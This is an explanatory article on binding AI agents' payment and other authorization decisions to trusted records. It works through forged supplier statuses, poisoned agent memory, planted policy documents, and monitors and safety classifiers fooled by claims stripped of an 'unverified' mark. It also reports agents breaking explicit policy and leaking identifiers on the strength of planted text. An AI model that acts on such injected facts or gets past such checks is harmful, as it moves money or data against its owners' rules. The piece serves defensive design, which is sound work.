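# Binding AI agents' authorization decisions to trusted records rather than memory

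## What an agent's authorization decision depends on

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, together with the program that runs it. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can read a mailbox, change a database, delete a file, publish a page or move money. Organizations usually attach conditions to these tools. For example, an agent may send a file outside the company only if the file is classified as public, publish a page only after an editor approves it, and delete a record only if the requester has permission to delete it. Authorization is the decision whether a particular action meets its conditions. Each condition depends on a fact outside the model, and an agent can pick up apparent facts from many places, including places where outsiders can write. Binding the decision to trusted records means taking those facts from the people and databases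 entitled to establish them, regardless of what the agent remembers or has read.

Suppose a company lets an agent pay an invoice only if the supplier's classification is "approved", a manager has approved that invoice, and the amount is within the requester's limit. An employee with a limit of 10,000 euros asks the agent to pay a supplier called Norwell 8,400 euros for invoice 1183. The amount is within the limit, but the company's supplier register lists Norwell as "under review" and no manager has approved the invoice. The agent should therefore not pay.

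### From request to tool call

The language model cannot pay anyone by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes a strict division of labor. The developer describes each tool to the model: what it does and which values it takes. The model can then return a tool call, which is a structured request to run one of those tools with particular values. Code outside the model runs the operation. For tools that the developer's own program runs, the exchange goes round in a loop:

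1. The program sends the model the user's message and the descriptions of the tools.
2. The model returns one or more tool calls.
3. The program runs each call and collects the output.
4. The program sends the model the earlier messages again, with the model's reply and the tool output added.
5. The program repeats the cycle until the model stops returning tool calls, usually because it has produced a final answer.

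In the example, the agent might first call a tool that opens the invoice, then one that searches the mailbox for "Norwell", and then the payment tool, passing it the supplier, the amount and the invoice number. Money moves only when the program runs that last call. By then the model's input includes the employee's request, the text of the invoice and a few emails. Anthropic's format puts tool output in a message with the user's role, in blocks marked as tool results.

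Two further kinds of material reach the model the same way. Retrieved context is the documents, messages or memory entries that the program fetches and places in the model's input for the current task. Agent memory is text or records that an agent stores and reads back in later tasks or sessions. Anthropic lists memory among the tools that the developer's program executes, next to file editing and shell commands, so reading a memory returns whatever an earlier session wrote. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, assume an attacker who can write into such stores. They also describe a project instruction file that the agent can edit and that the program loads as a user message at the start of the next session. In this case, the text's position in the input matters as well as its content. If the agent copied a sentence from a supplier's email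 into the file, that sentence could appear in the next session where the user's own instructions belong.

Prompt injection exploits this mixing. An attacker plants text in material the agent reads to change what the agent does. The indirect form needs no access to the system. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a candidate who hides instructions in a CV. The recruiter's screening model, which should only score the CV, follows them. Databases once had a similar weakness, which developers can close with parameterized queries that guarantee the database engine never executes data as a command. A language model offers no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far and has no built-in distinction between instruction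 and data. David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection, and he advises designers to constrain what the system can do by using deterministic safeguards rather than language models. Fei and colleagues report a similar shift in research. Adaptive attacks, which an attacker adjusts to the defense, have repeatedly beaten detectors that try to separate injected instructions from data, and a stronger line of work limits the agent's actions instead of filtering what it reads.

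### The policy, the facts and the check

Limiting actions takes three things that are easy to run together. The policy is the rule. The authorization facts are the statements that must be true before the rule allows an action. The enforcement point is code outside the model that allows or blocks each tool call. In symbols, the enforcement point should

allow action *a* if and only if *P*(*a*, *F*) holds,

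where *a* is the tool call with all its values, *F* is the set of authorization facts, and *P* is the policy, written as a test that comes out true or false. For the invoice, *a* is "pay Norwell 8,400 euros for invoice 1183", and *P* joins three conditions with "and": Norwell's classification is "approved", a manager's approval of invoice 1183 exists, and 8,400 does not exceed the requester's limit. With the facts as they stand, the conditions come out false, false and true. *P*(*a*, *F*) is false, and the enforcement point blocks the call.

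"If and only if" rules out both approving an action that fails the conditions and refusing one that meets them. An agent that refused every payment would never break the company's rule, but it would be useless. *PolicyGuide* (2026), a system for keeping agents within a policy over a whole workflow, addresses both errors. It authorizes a tool that changes something only when tool-confirmed facts meet every prerequisite in the policy and the user has consented where the policy requires it, and it adds no prerequisites of its own. The runtime blocks the call until these conditions are met.

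A model can break a rule even when its instructions include it, and a well-formed call can still be unauthorized. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes syntactic validity, which means that a call fits the tool's interface, from semantic authorization, which means that the policy permits that operation with that information for that task and destination. Its synthetic benchmark tested whether agents would put protected information into the values of their tool calls. Across five model configurations, agents violated explicit policy in 40 of 90 restricted sessions. The benchmark deliberately varied the pressure on the models and tested disclosure, so this figure does not estimate how often an accounts agent would overpay.

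An enforcement point also depends on the application around it. *Agenra* (2026) presents a language for writing authorization policies and a monitor that checks each call before it runs. The application must correctly describe the tools and their effects, classify sources, provide trusted lookup rules and issue approvals. The agent may propose calls but may not change the policy, register values or issue approvals. Under these conditions, the monitor is meant to block a forbidden call even when the agent proposes it deliberately.

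*Agenra* also names two problems that the monitor cannot repair. The first is a fault in *P*, where the policy's author left out a requirement and the monitor therefore cannot enforce it. The second is that even a trusted retrieval tool can return text that an attacker wrote. That text becomes a fault in *F* when the application treats it as establishing a fact, and careful programming of the check cannot prevent this. Code that compares "approved" with "approved" correctly returns "true" even if the first "approved" came from Norwell's own covering letter.

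In some systems, such as what Fei and colleagues call request-derived authorizers, the policy itself depends on text from the session. One of these, Progent, reads the user's request before any tool runs and lists the permitted tools, with constraints on their values. A proxy (a program between the agent and its tools) then enforces these limits on every call. If the text read as the request did not come from the user, the error enters through *P* as well. The invoice rule is simpler because the company wrote it in advance, and only the facts vary from one payment to the next.

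### Who may establish each fact

Those facts come in three kinds, and each has a different owner.

| Kind of fact | What it concerns | Who may establish it | In the Norwell case | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | A thing or a party, such as a file or a supplier | The owner of the data or the register; here, the purchasing staff | "Under review" | No |
| Approval | One action | A person with authority over that action; here, a manager | None for invoice 1183 | No |
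| Permission | The requester | Whoever administers the requester's rights; here, the finance staff | Limit of 10,000 euros against 8,400 requested | Yes |

They also differ in how long they apply. A supplier's classification and a spending limit apply to every action they cover until their owner changes them, while an approval covers a single invoice. A manager's approval of invoice 1182 last week doesn't cover invoice 1183, and a good payment history with Norwell doesn't count as approval either. The policy requires a manager's approval so that someone looks at the specific invoice before it is paid.

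*A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) gives a compact notation for who is entitled to what. It separates authentication, which determines who made a statement, from authorization, which determines whether to trust that speaker on that statement. In its logic, "*A* says *s*" means that the party *A* has stated *s*, and "*A* controls *s*" means that if *A* says *s*, then *s* is true. In these terms, the purchasing staff control the statement "Norwell is an approved supplier". The manager, however senior, does not control that statement, and the purchasing staff do not control "invoice 1183 has a manager's approval". The employee who wants the invoice paid controls none of the three facts, even though the request is genuine and the company knows who sent it.

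The same logic has a notation for quoting, so when the employee writes that the manager has approved the invoice, this is recorded as the employee saying that the manager says it. It doesn't follow that the manager said it, unless the company has decided to trust the employee's reports of what managers say. Much of what an agent reads is quotation of this sort, including forwarded messages, meeting notes, summaries, and its own memory entries. A quotation may be accurate, but it still lacks the authority of a statement made directly by the person quoted.

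An authoritative source is the person or system entitled to establish a fact, reached through a channel that authenticates that person or system. A message with the manager's name on it is not enough if the channel doesn't verify who sent it. An authenticated message from a colleague in sales is not enough either, because that colleague isn't entitled to give the approval. For classifications and permissions, the authoritative source is often a system of record, the database or register that an organization treats as the official version of a fact. An enforcement point can query it at the moment of payment. An approval also needs a record, but a person has to make the decision first.

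### Complete mediation

Computer security researchers worked out much of this long before language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles. Complete mediation, which the paper calls the primary underpinning of a protection system, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. This principle has two corollaries that bear directly on agents. Designers need a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They should also be skeptical of any proposal to gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check, and if someone's authority changes, the system must update the remembered results.

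The natural place to check an agent's authorization is the tool call, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. Every call has to pass through the check. But Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished by the time the developer's program sees the response. A check that exists only in the developer's program does not run before those calls.

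The warning about remembered results applies to agent memory. Suppose the agent correctly noted last spring that Norwell was an approved supplier, but the register has since changed. Even without an attack, an enforcement point that relied on that note for the classification would approve a supplier that the purchasing staff are still reviewing.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend fail-safe defaults, which refuse access unless some condition positively permits it. They reason that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a wrongful refusal, which people quickly notice, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let someone in, which can go unnoticed in normal use. An enforcement point applies this principle to a single check by failing closed, which means it refuses the action if it cannot complete the check. For example, if the supplier register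 is down, the agent does not pay Norwell.

### The confused deputy

Complete mediation ensures that a check takes place but doesn't specify whose authority the check should consider. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates the problem with a 1970s compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The operators had also given the compiler a license to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user learned that file's name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and the billing information was lost.

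The operating system checked the request, and the compiler did have the right to write there. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources", the user who had invoked it and the license, with no way to indicate which one a given write should use. He finds the obvious fixes inadequate. The compiler could not refuse all file names in other directories, because users had good reasons to name them, and a special test for the billing file would have left the other sensitive files exposed. He also observes that the code was correct when written and became wrong when the operators added the license.

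His preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to write to it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file along with the request, and the compiler would use its own capability to write the statistics. A user with no right to the billing file would have had no capability for it to give the compiler.

An agent with a payment tool is in much the same position as that compiler. The company gives it the power to pay, but the payee's name, the amount and the supporting facts can come from text written by an employee, a supplier or a stranger. An agent that was harmless when it only read invoices can become dangerous once somebody adds the payment tool, just as Hardy's compiler did once it had its license. David C thinks the modern case is worse, because programmers can mitigate a classical confused deputy,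 whereas he calls a language model "inherently confusable". He tells designers to measure the possible damage by what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, which for the accounts agent means any payment the tool will accept. The payment service would receive a well-formed call with the company's credentials, and nothing in the call would show that the word "approved" had come from Norwell.

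## How injected text satisfies a correctly enforced policy

The accounts agent's rule requires Norwell to be an approved supplier. A program can only check this through some record, and whether the rule protects the company depends on which record it uses. A program that queries the supplier register finds that Norwell is "under review" and blocks the payment. A program that looks for Norwell's status in the model's context finds whatever somebody has written there. The policy requires Norwell to be approved, but this second program only checks whether the context contains a statement that it is.

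In the notation of the previous section, the company wants the enforcement point to compute *P*(*a*, *F*), where *F* holds the facts as their owners established them. The system instead computes *P*(*a*, *F*<sub>C</sub>), where *F*<sub>C</sub> holds the statements it finds in *C*, the model's input. The two results agree as long as the relevant statements in *C* are complete, true and current. An outsider who can write into *C* can choose part of *F*<sub>C</sub>. The enforcement point then evaluates *P* correctly and allows a call that the company's rule forbids, although nobody has bypassed the check, edited the policy or stolen a password.

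In the terms of Abadi and colleagues, the missing premise is that *C* "controls" supplier classifications. *C* is a mixture of emails, documents and notes by many people, and the program behaves as if somebody at the company had decided to give it that control, though nobody ever did.

This mistake can occur in several places in the code. It is easiest to spot where the model itself judges whether the conditions hold. In other systems, the model fills in a field of the tool call, such as the supplier's status, and ordinary code compares that field with the required value. In still others, the code searches the agent's memory directly, without using a model. A reviewer could easily mistake these last two designs for sound safeguards because the comparison is deterministic, but its input is still text that an outsider may have written.

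### Four steps from text to fact

In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) break the route into four steps (write, store, retrieve and comply), which they call the Trust Laundering Chain. For an authorization fact, the steps work as follows.

1. **Text enters.** Someone uploads a document, sends an email or types a message to the agent. The platform usually still knows something about the source at this point, such as the account that uploaded the file or the address that sent the email.
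2. **The platform stores it.** A typical document store computes a numerical representation of the text's meaning, so that later searches can find it, and saves the two together. If the platform does not also save who supplied the text, the source is lost here.
3. **The program retrieves it.** When a related task comes up, the program fetches the stored passages that best match the query. The match depends on subject matter and takes no account of whether the writer was entitled to decide anything.
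4. **The check accepts it.** The model, or the code that reads the model's output, treats the statement as an established fact.

According to Ahad and colleagues, LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, three frameworks for building agents, carry out step 2 without any source label by default. In such a store, no label distinguishes an outsider's upload from the company's own documents. Saving the source would not be enough by itself, because a check that doesn't use the label would make the same mistake at step 4.

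An attack can also work without memory if the agent opens a supplier's email during the payment task and takes the forged classification from it. If the text is stored in memory, though, it can affect a task that a different employee starts weeks later.

### Three forgeries against the invoice rule

The first example concerns the classification. Norwell submits its paperwork through a supplier portal, and one page looks like an internal purchasing note that lists Norwell as approved. The portal files all uploads in the shared document store without recording who uploaded them. When an employee asks the agent to pay invoice 1183, the agent searches for Norwell's status and finds the page. The program has relied on the document store when it should have queried the supplier register. The three conditions now evaluate to true, false and true, and the enforcement point still blocks the payment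 because no approval exists.

Norwell forges the approval differently, by replying to the email thread about invoice 1183 and reporting that the manager has approved it. While sorting the mailbox, the agent saves a short note that the invoice has been approved. The agent is now the author of a claim that came from a supplier. A few days later it retrieves the note and counts the approval condition as met, so the program has trusted the agent's memory instead of an approval record. With both forgeries in place, all three conditions evaluate to true, and the payment service sends Norwell 8,400 euros.

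Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* illustrates this kind of forgery with an employee's notebook. Someone secretly adds a line saying that a certain person's requests are already approved. The line has no effect until that person makes a request and the employee checks the notebook.

Invoice 1183, at 8,400 euros, is within the employee's limit of 10,000. Suppose that the purchasing staff have since approved Norwell and a manager has approved a later invoice for 14,000 euros, so the requester's limit is the only obstacle. The employee tells the agent that the limit is 20,000 euros and asks it to remember this, and the agent stores the figure with the employee's other preferences. No outsider is involved, and the company knows who made the statement, but only the finance staff may set spending limits. The program has used the employee's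 claim about their own limit instead of the finance staff's record.

The log would look normal in each successful case. For invoice 1183, it would show a request from an employee, a supplier status of "approved", a manager's approval, an amount within the limit and the decision to allow the call. Every entry would accurately record what the enforcement point received and did, and an auditor who reran the policy on the logged values would get the same answer. To find the forgery, the auditor would have to compare those values with the supplier register and the manager's actual decisions. Logging the retrieved passages too may not help, because the platform discarded the uploader's identity before the payment task began.

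### Planted policy documents in a shared store

Ahad and colleagues tested whether language models complete the fourth step. They built a reporting pipeline of three agents. One retrieves the organization's governance policies, another summarizes the obligations, and the last writes a report. All three draw on a shared store containing 90 ordinary background documents. The reports must not include certain identifiers, such as customer and patient numbers. The researchers then added a single document, written like a compliance policy, that led the agents to include such an identifier. They compared the results with and without this document.

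They repeated this with 70 planted documents, 50 about finance and 20 about health records. The main analysis excludes five because the model disclosed the identifier just as often without them. The main test model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, puts its reasoning in a separate field that researchers can read. In 59 of the 65 remaining cases, the model cited the planted document in its reasoning as authority for including the identifier, then included it. In the other six, it included the identifier without citing the document. In trying to follow the organization's rules, the agents accepted an outsider's text as one of them.

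The experiment differs slightly from the Norwell forgeries. Its planted documents were written to look like policy, so the error entered through *P*, whereas a false supplier status enters through *F*. Its pipeline also had no separate enforcement point that could have stopped the disclosure. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models treat retrieved text as authoritative, but it did not test a payment check.

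The measured harm from the planted documents depends on how violations are counted. Across five models, the average violation rate rose by 51 to 69 percentage points when a planted document was in the store. A plain text search found the prohibited field in only about 19 percent of outputs, while a broader measure that added a judging model's verdict gave 88 percent. Ahad and colleagues attribute the gap to outputs that convey the identifier without naming it. The large effect therefore depends mostly on the judging model's verdicts. Another weakness is that gpt-oss-20b, one of the five models tested, also generated many of the planted documents, although the other four showed the effect too.

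The effect lasted without further action by the attacker. In tests of 14 of the most effective documents on four models, measured safety fell to about 19 percent of its starting value within five sessions. The effect was still present after 20 sessions.

Four safety classifiers, models trained to flag harmful or manipulative text, checked the material at upload, at retrieval and in the final report. AprielGuard, whose training covered memory poisoning, and IBM's Granite Guardian flagged nothing at 508 checkpoints. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20 percent of the final reports, and WildGuard flagged 30 percent of them and 14 percent of the documents at upload. The paper's abstract reports zero detections for all four classifiers at 510 checkpoints, but its detailed results contradict this.

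All four classifiers caught ten entries modeled on two older attacks. Ahad and colleagues conclude that their own documents get through because of their policy style. A small extra test only partly supports this. When they stripped five documents down to blunt instructions, WildGuard caught four, but AprielGuard and Granite Guardian still caught only one each. Whatever the style, a classifier that reads only the text has no record of who supplied it.

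The researchers ran three existing methods for tracing agent failures on 64 violations they knew the planted document had caused. One method attributed all 64 to the model, another split them evenly between the model and the memory, and the third classified them all as ambiguous. An organization that acts on the first result will retrain or replace the model but leave the document in the store, where the next model will retrieve it.

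A more direct test did work. The researchers removed stored entries one at a time, reran the pipeline and checked whether the violation disappeared. This identified the planted document in 21 of 24 attack scenarios where the violation was reproducible, and it raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios. But someone has to know the outcome was wrong before running this test, and nothing in the log of the Norwell payment suggests that it was.

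### When a claim loses its "unverified" mark

Some organizations add a second model, often called a monitor, that reads a proposed action and approves or refuses it. The monitor typically sees a summary or a stored note rather than the original evidence. In *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026), Hu measured what happens when such a note keeps the claim that an action is authorized but drops the fact that nobody has verified the claim.

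Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be legitimate with proper authorization, such as approving a vendor invoice that has no matching purchase order. Each monitor saw every action with four versions of the accompanying note: no claim of authorization, a claim marked as unverified and attributed to the planning agent, the bare claim, and a claim marked as verified. The action and the claim itself stayed the same. These are the approval rates for six of the eleven monitors, in percent:

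| Monitor | No claim | Claim marked "unverified" | Bare claim | Claim marked "verified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3 | 5.2 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1 | 8.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5 | 6.0 | 98.5 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0 | 48.0 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first four monitors approved actions much more often when a claim was no longer marked as unverified. They approved a claim with no stated verification status about as often as a verified one. The mark made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-3B, which rarely approved an action without a claim but nearly always approved one when the note contained a claim marked as unverified. Six of the eleven monitors approved marked claims at rates between 65 and 100 percent.

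Naming the speaker also worked much less well than marking the authorization "unverified". In the same test, Qwen2.5-14B approved 87 percent of the risky actions when the note described the authorization as reported by the requester, and 16 percent when the note used the word "unverified". The invoice rule should not accept a requester's report as a manager's approval.

Hu then had ordinary components produce the note, with no attacker involved. One model summarized the handoff and another compressed it for memory. Across three monitors, approval of risky actions rose from 0–5 percent to 57–81 percent. A better summarizer kept the wording about verification in 98 percent of cases, but two monitors still approved 43 and 48 percent of the risky actions. Its summaries often stated the authorization as the main point and moved the caveat to the end. An attacker who plants a claim in such a pipeline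 may not need to remove the warning, because routine rewriting can remove it.

The obvious repair is to tell the monitor to distrust such claims. Hu added an instruction that authorization counts only if someone has verified it, and that the monitor must refuse or escalate anything merely asserted. Six open-weight models reacted very differently:

- Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-7B stopped responding to the loss of the mark, as intended.
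- Qwen2.5-1.5B became more sensitive to the loss of the mark than before.
- Llama-3.1-8B refused nearly everything, and approved only about 2 percent of safe requests even when the note called their authorization verified.

A company can't rely on one instruction if its effect changes this much from model to model, since replacing the monitor could undo the protection or halt legitimate work. Better models would not make the instruction secure either, because "verified" was only a word in the note in the experiment. A monitor that follows the instruction perfectly will still approve a forged claim if the forger includes that word.

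Hu's figures come from a small set of handwritten actions and mostly from small models (the largest open-weight model in the main test had 14 billion parameters), so they do not show how the strongest models of 2026 would judge the same notes. Tests on two independently written benchmarks showed smaller effects in the same direction. Reporting a supervisor's authorization, without saying whether anyone had verified it, raised average approval across nine monitors from 16 to 30 percent for harmful prompts and from 53 to 74 percent for unsafe agent actions.

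### How realistic the threat is

An attacker needs to get text into the agent's memory, have the program retrieve it at the right moment, and have the check accept it. Getting text into memory can be easy. In MINJA, a memory injection attack published in 2025, the attacker is an ordinary user who can send the agent queries but has no direct access to its memory. The agent stores its answers to those queries and later retrieves them for other users. In the published tests, over 95 percent of injections succeeded, and the attack produced the intended wrong result more than 70 percent of the time on most datasets.

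These rates fell sharply under different conditions. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested MINJA on an agent that answers questions about health records and shares one memory among all staff. The attack tried to make the agent return another patient's data. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded in 62 percent of attempts on GPT-4o-mini and 53 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory started with six legitimate entries, two of them about the patient in question, success fell to below 7 percent and to zero, respectively. The correct entries crowded out the planted ones or gave the model a better example to follow.

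The protection weakened when the agent retrieved ten entries instead of three, and attack success rose again to 38 percent on GPT-4o-mini and 27 percent on Llama. All of these figures come from one pair of patients and a system that matches entries by spelling, so they may not carry over to stores that search by meaning. Sunil and colleagues expect a real hospital system with millions of records to be much harder to attack, which seems plausible where many correct entries concern the same patient. But there may be no correct entries to counter a forged approval, because an agent's memory is unlikely to record that a manager has *not* approved invoice 1183.

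Commercial products have had the same weakness. Researchers at Cisco found a way to compromise the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and called it MemoryTrap. Cisco's Idan Habler explains in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that the attacker influenced both the persistent memory and other places from which the agent takes trusted instructions. A single poisoned entry could spread to later sessions, other users and subagents (helper agents that carry out part of a task). Cisco has disclosed the method, and the weakness has a fix.

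The clearest evidence from outside the laboratory comes from advertising. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described companies that plant entries in AI assistants' memories so that the assistants will later recommend them. Over 60 days, the researchers found 50 distinct prompts connected with 31 organizations in 14 industries, according to Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* (2026). Many of the prompts were embedded in website buttons that offered to summarize a page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with the text already filled in, including an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

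Microsoft's figures count attempts to influence recommendations. They don't show how many attempts succeeded, and they don't cover forged approvals. Ahad and colleagues misread the figures when they cite them as evidence of 31 organizations caught in the cycle of pointless retraining, because these organizations were connected with the planting. The findings still show that ordinary businesses will write into other people's assistants when they have something to gain. A supplier who wants an invoice paid has a stronger motive than a website owner who wants a recommendation.

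None of the cases above involved a forged approval that moved money, but that is less reassuring than it would be for an attack with immediate effects. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cites David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, who says an assistant may recall a planted fact and act on it weeks later, in a conversation in which the attacker takes no part. Homeland Security Newswire describes 2,614 simulated attack sequences in which some poisoned agents behaved normally through much of an interaction, and evaluations that looked only at individual steps could miss the attack until its effects appeared.

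## Why reading the text cannot establish who wrote it

The classifiers and monitors described so far failed on particular texts, but Fei and colleagues prove a limit that applies to all of them, however capable they become. An authorizer that has only text to go on can separate forged records from genuine ones only as far as the texts differ. If Norwell writes exactly what the company's own staff would have written, the authorizer cannot tell the forgery from a genuine record.

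### The text-only bound

The proof concerns pipelines, meaning everything between the text and the verdict, such as a model that summarizes the mailbox followed by a check that reads the summary. A pipeline is text-only if nothing in its input except the text itself indicates who wrote which part. A model that reads an email thread to judge whether a manager has approved an invoice is text-only, and so is ordinary code that searches the agent's memory for the word "approved". Role labels separate the user's messages from tool output, but they don't help tell a genuine document from a forged one, because both arrive through the same tool with the same label.

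Suppose the input contains a note that the manager has approved invoice 1183. Let *t* be everything the pipeline reads, including the note. The bound compares two cases:

- *P*<sub>L</sub> is the probability distribution of *t* when a legitimate source wrote the note, and *p*<sub>L</sub> is the probability that the pipeline then allows the payment.
- *P*<sub>A</sub> is the distribution of *t* when the attacker wrote the note, and *p*<sub>A</sub> is the probability that the pipeline then allows the payment.

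(These distributions have nothing to do with the policy *P*.) The distance between them is the total variation distance, TV. To find it, imagine every possible yes-or-no test on the text, such as "does the note quote a purchase order number?" For each test, compare the share of genuine inputs that pass with the share of forged ones. TV is the largest difference that any test can produce. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The theorem states that for every text-only pipeline,

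*p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub> ≤ TV(*P*<sub>L</sub>, *P*<sub>A</sub>).

If TV is 0.10 and the authorizer accepts 95 percent of genuine records, it must accept at least 85 percent of forged ones.

The proof is short. Let *g*(*t*) be the probability that the pipeline allows the payment after reading *t*. The pipeline has no other information, so *g* is the same function in both cases. Averaging it over each distribution and subtracting gives

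*p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub> = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> [*P*<sub>L</sub>(*t*) − *P*<sub>A</sub>(*t*)] *g*(*t*).

Since *g*(*t*) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when *g*(*t*) is 1 for every text that is more likely to be genuine than forged and 0 for all others. This maximum equals TV, so no pipeline can exceed it.

The bound is also tight, meaning that some text-only pipeline reaches it. One such pipeline is the rule that maximizes the sum, "allow if this text is likelier under *P*<sub>L</sub>", although building it would require knowing both distributions. Suppose that 95 percent of genuine notes and 85 percent of forged ones quote a purchase order number, and that the inputs are otherwise alike. TV is then 0.10, and a check that accepts only notes with the number reaches the bound by accepting 95 percent of genuine notes and 85 percent of forged ones.

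The trade-off can be worse than the bound. If the shares were 60 and 50 percent, TV would still be 0.10. But to accept 95 percent of genuine notes, the authorizer would also have to accept most notes without a number, and it would then accept about 94 percent of forgeries.

The table gives the best results that the bound permits at four distances.

| TV | Forged records accepted if the authorizer accepts 95% of genuine ones | Genuine records accepted if the authorizer accepts only 5% of forged ones |
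|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 95% | at most 5% |
| 0.10 | at least 85% | at most 15% |
| 0.50 | at least 45% | at most 55% |
| 0.90 | at least 5% | at most 95% |

The first row covers perfect imitation. If the attacker copies the format and usual values of genuine records, and the rest of the input doesn't depend on who wrote the record, then *P*<sub>A</sub> = *P*<sub>L</sub>. Every text-only pipeline then accepts forged records exactly as often as genuine ones, so it can refuse every forged record only by refusing every genuine one too.

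Even the result in the last row gives limited assurance for payments, because an attacker can try again. If each forgery had an independent 5 percent chance of succeeding, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 64 percent of the time.

Authenticating the user's words does not remove the limit when the user relies on a document for a fact. The employee's request to pay Norwell reads the same whether the approval note is genuine or forged, so proving what the employee typed does not show which it is. The limit also applies to memory that the program reads back. It stops mattering once the system authenticates the document's source, for example by checking a signature on the tool's output, which a forger cannot produce by imitating the wording.

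### Injected instructions and injected facts

The size of TV depends heavily on what the attacker writes. An invoice with instructions for the agent to ignore its rules and pay at once is unusual, because genuine invoices don't contain instructions for the software that reads them. In Fei and colleagues' terms, an injected instruction has no legitimate twin. A detector may therefore be able to recognize it from the text alone, and in their tests recent models usually did so when summarizing a session.

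An injected line that reads "Norwell: approved supplier" has the same wording as the lines purchasing staff write about every supplier they approve. The injected line contains no command, and it's false only because it contradicts the supplier register. The same models mostly passed on injected data of this kind without any warning.

Detecting instructions is not reliable either. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three injection detectors on an instruction with harmless wording inside an ordinary document, and all three gave it scores of 0.07 or lower. One of them had scored the same instruction at 0.523 when it stood alone. Even with a perfect instruction detector, a company would still pay Norwell based on a false status line, because that line contains no instruction.

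### What better models can change

Stronger models may catch some forgeries that today's models miss, because real forgers make mistakes, such as using an outdated form or naming a manager who was on leave that day. A model can also compare the note with the rest of the input, and the bound covers that evidence too. For example, if genuine approvals normally follow a question from the manager and this one doesn't, TV is above zero and a good model can use that difference.

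The proof holds however intelligent the authorizer is and however much computing power it has, so a better model can approach the bound but not beat it. The attacker can partly control where the bound lies. Norwell has emails from the company to copy and can use the same improved models to write its forgeries. A three-word status line gives it few chances to make a mistake.

A model could also telephone the manager or query the supplier register. This would work, but the model would then rely on evidence from outside the text, and the enforcement point can query the register without a model.

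Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, use similar mathematics to examine how well anyone could tell from the model's internal representations whether a passage came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted passages are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is now the distance between the two sets of representations. When TV is 0.10, that rate is 45 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The overlap between the two sets is easy to prove for single words, because the model initially represents a word such as "approved" the same way whoever wrote it. The paper assumes, but does not prove, that the sets also overlap in later stages of processing, which take context into account.

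Their result doesn't apply to a policy engine outside the model, but Fei and colleagues' bound still applies if that engine reads only the same text as the model.

A source label would give the model more than the text to go on, but the model might not rely on it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge who is speaking by how the text sounds, even when its label indicates otherwise. Their attack, which planted made-up reasoning that models mistook for their own, succeeded 60 percent of the time against frontier models.

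*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion without using probabilities. Louck used a program to search every reachable state of a small formal model of agent memory, with three memory slots and at most two sessions. Whenever the check relied on a memory's content, or on a history of sources that could be worked out from the content, the search found a path to an unauthorized action, in which an outsider's text enters memory and the agent paraphrases it, then acts on the paraphrase. The security condition also failed when the system did not record a memory's origin at the time it wrote the memory. Louck takes the origin from the channel through which the text arrives, never from the text itself, and the guarantees assume that the system authenticates that channel. The finding that the check needs an origin recorded at writing and independent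 of the content covers only this small model, but in any system, rereading a text cannot recover a source that the system has discarded.

### The requirement for a verdict

These limits lead to a requirement that any remedy must meet. Let *V*(*a*, *R*, *C*) be the verdict on a proposed action *a*, where *R* stands for the trusted records and *C* for all the text the agent can retrieve, including its memory. The policy stays the same throughout. For every *a* and *R*, and for any two versions of the text *C* and *C*′:

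if *V*(*a*, *R*, *C*) = deny, then *V*(*a*, *R*, *C*′) = deny.

If the proposed action and the trusted records stay the same, no change to the retrievable text may turn a refusal into permission. For example, as long as the register lists Norwell as "under review" and no approval record exists, the verdict on invoice 1183 must remain "deny", whatever Norwell uploads, emails or gets the agent to remember.

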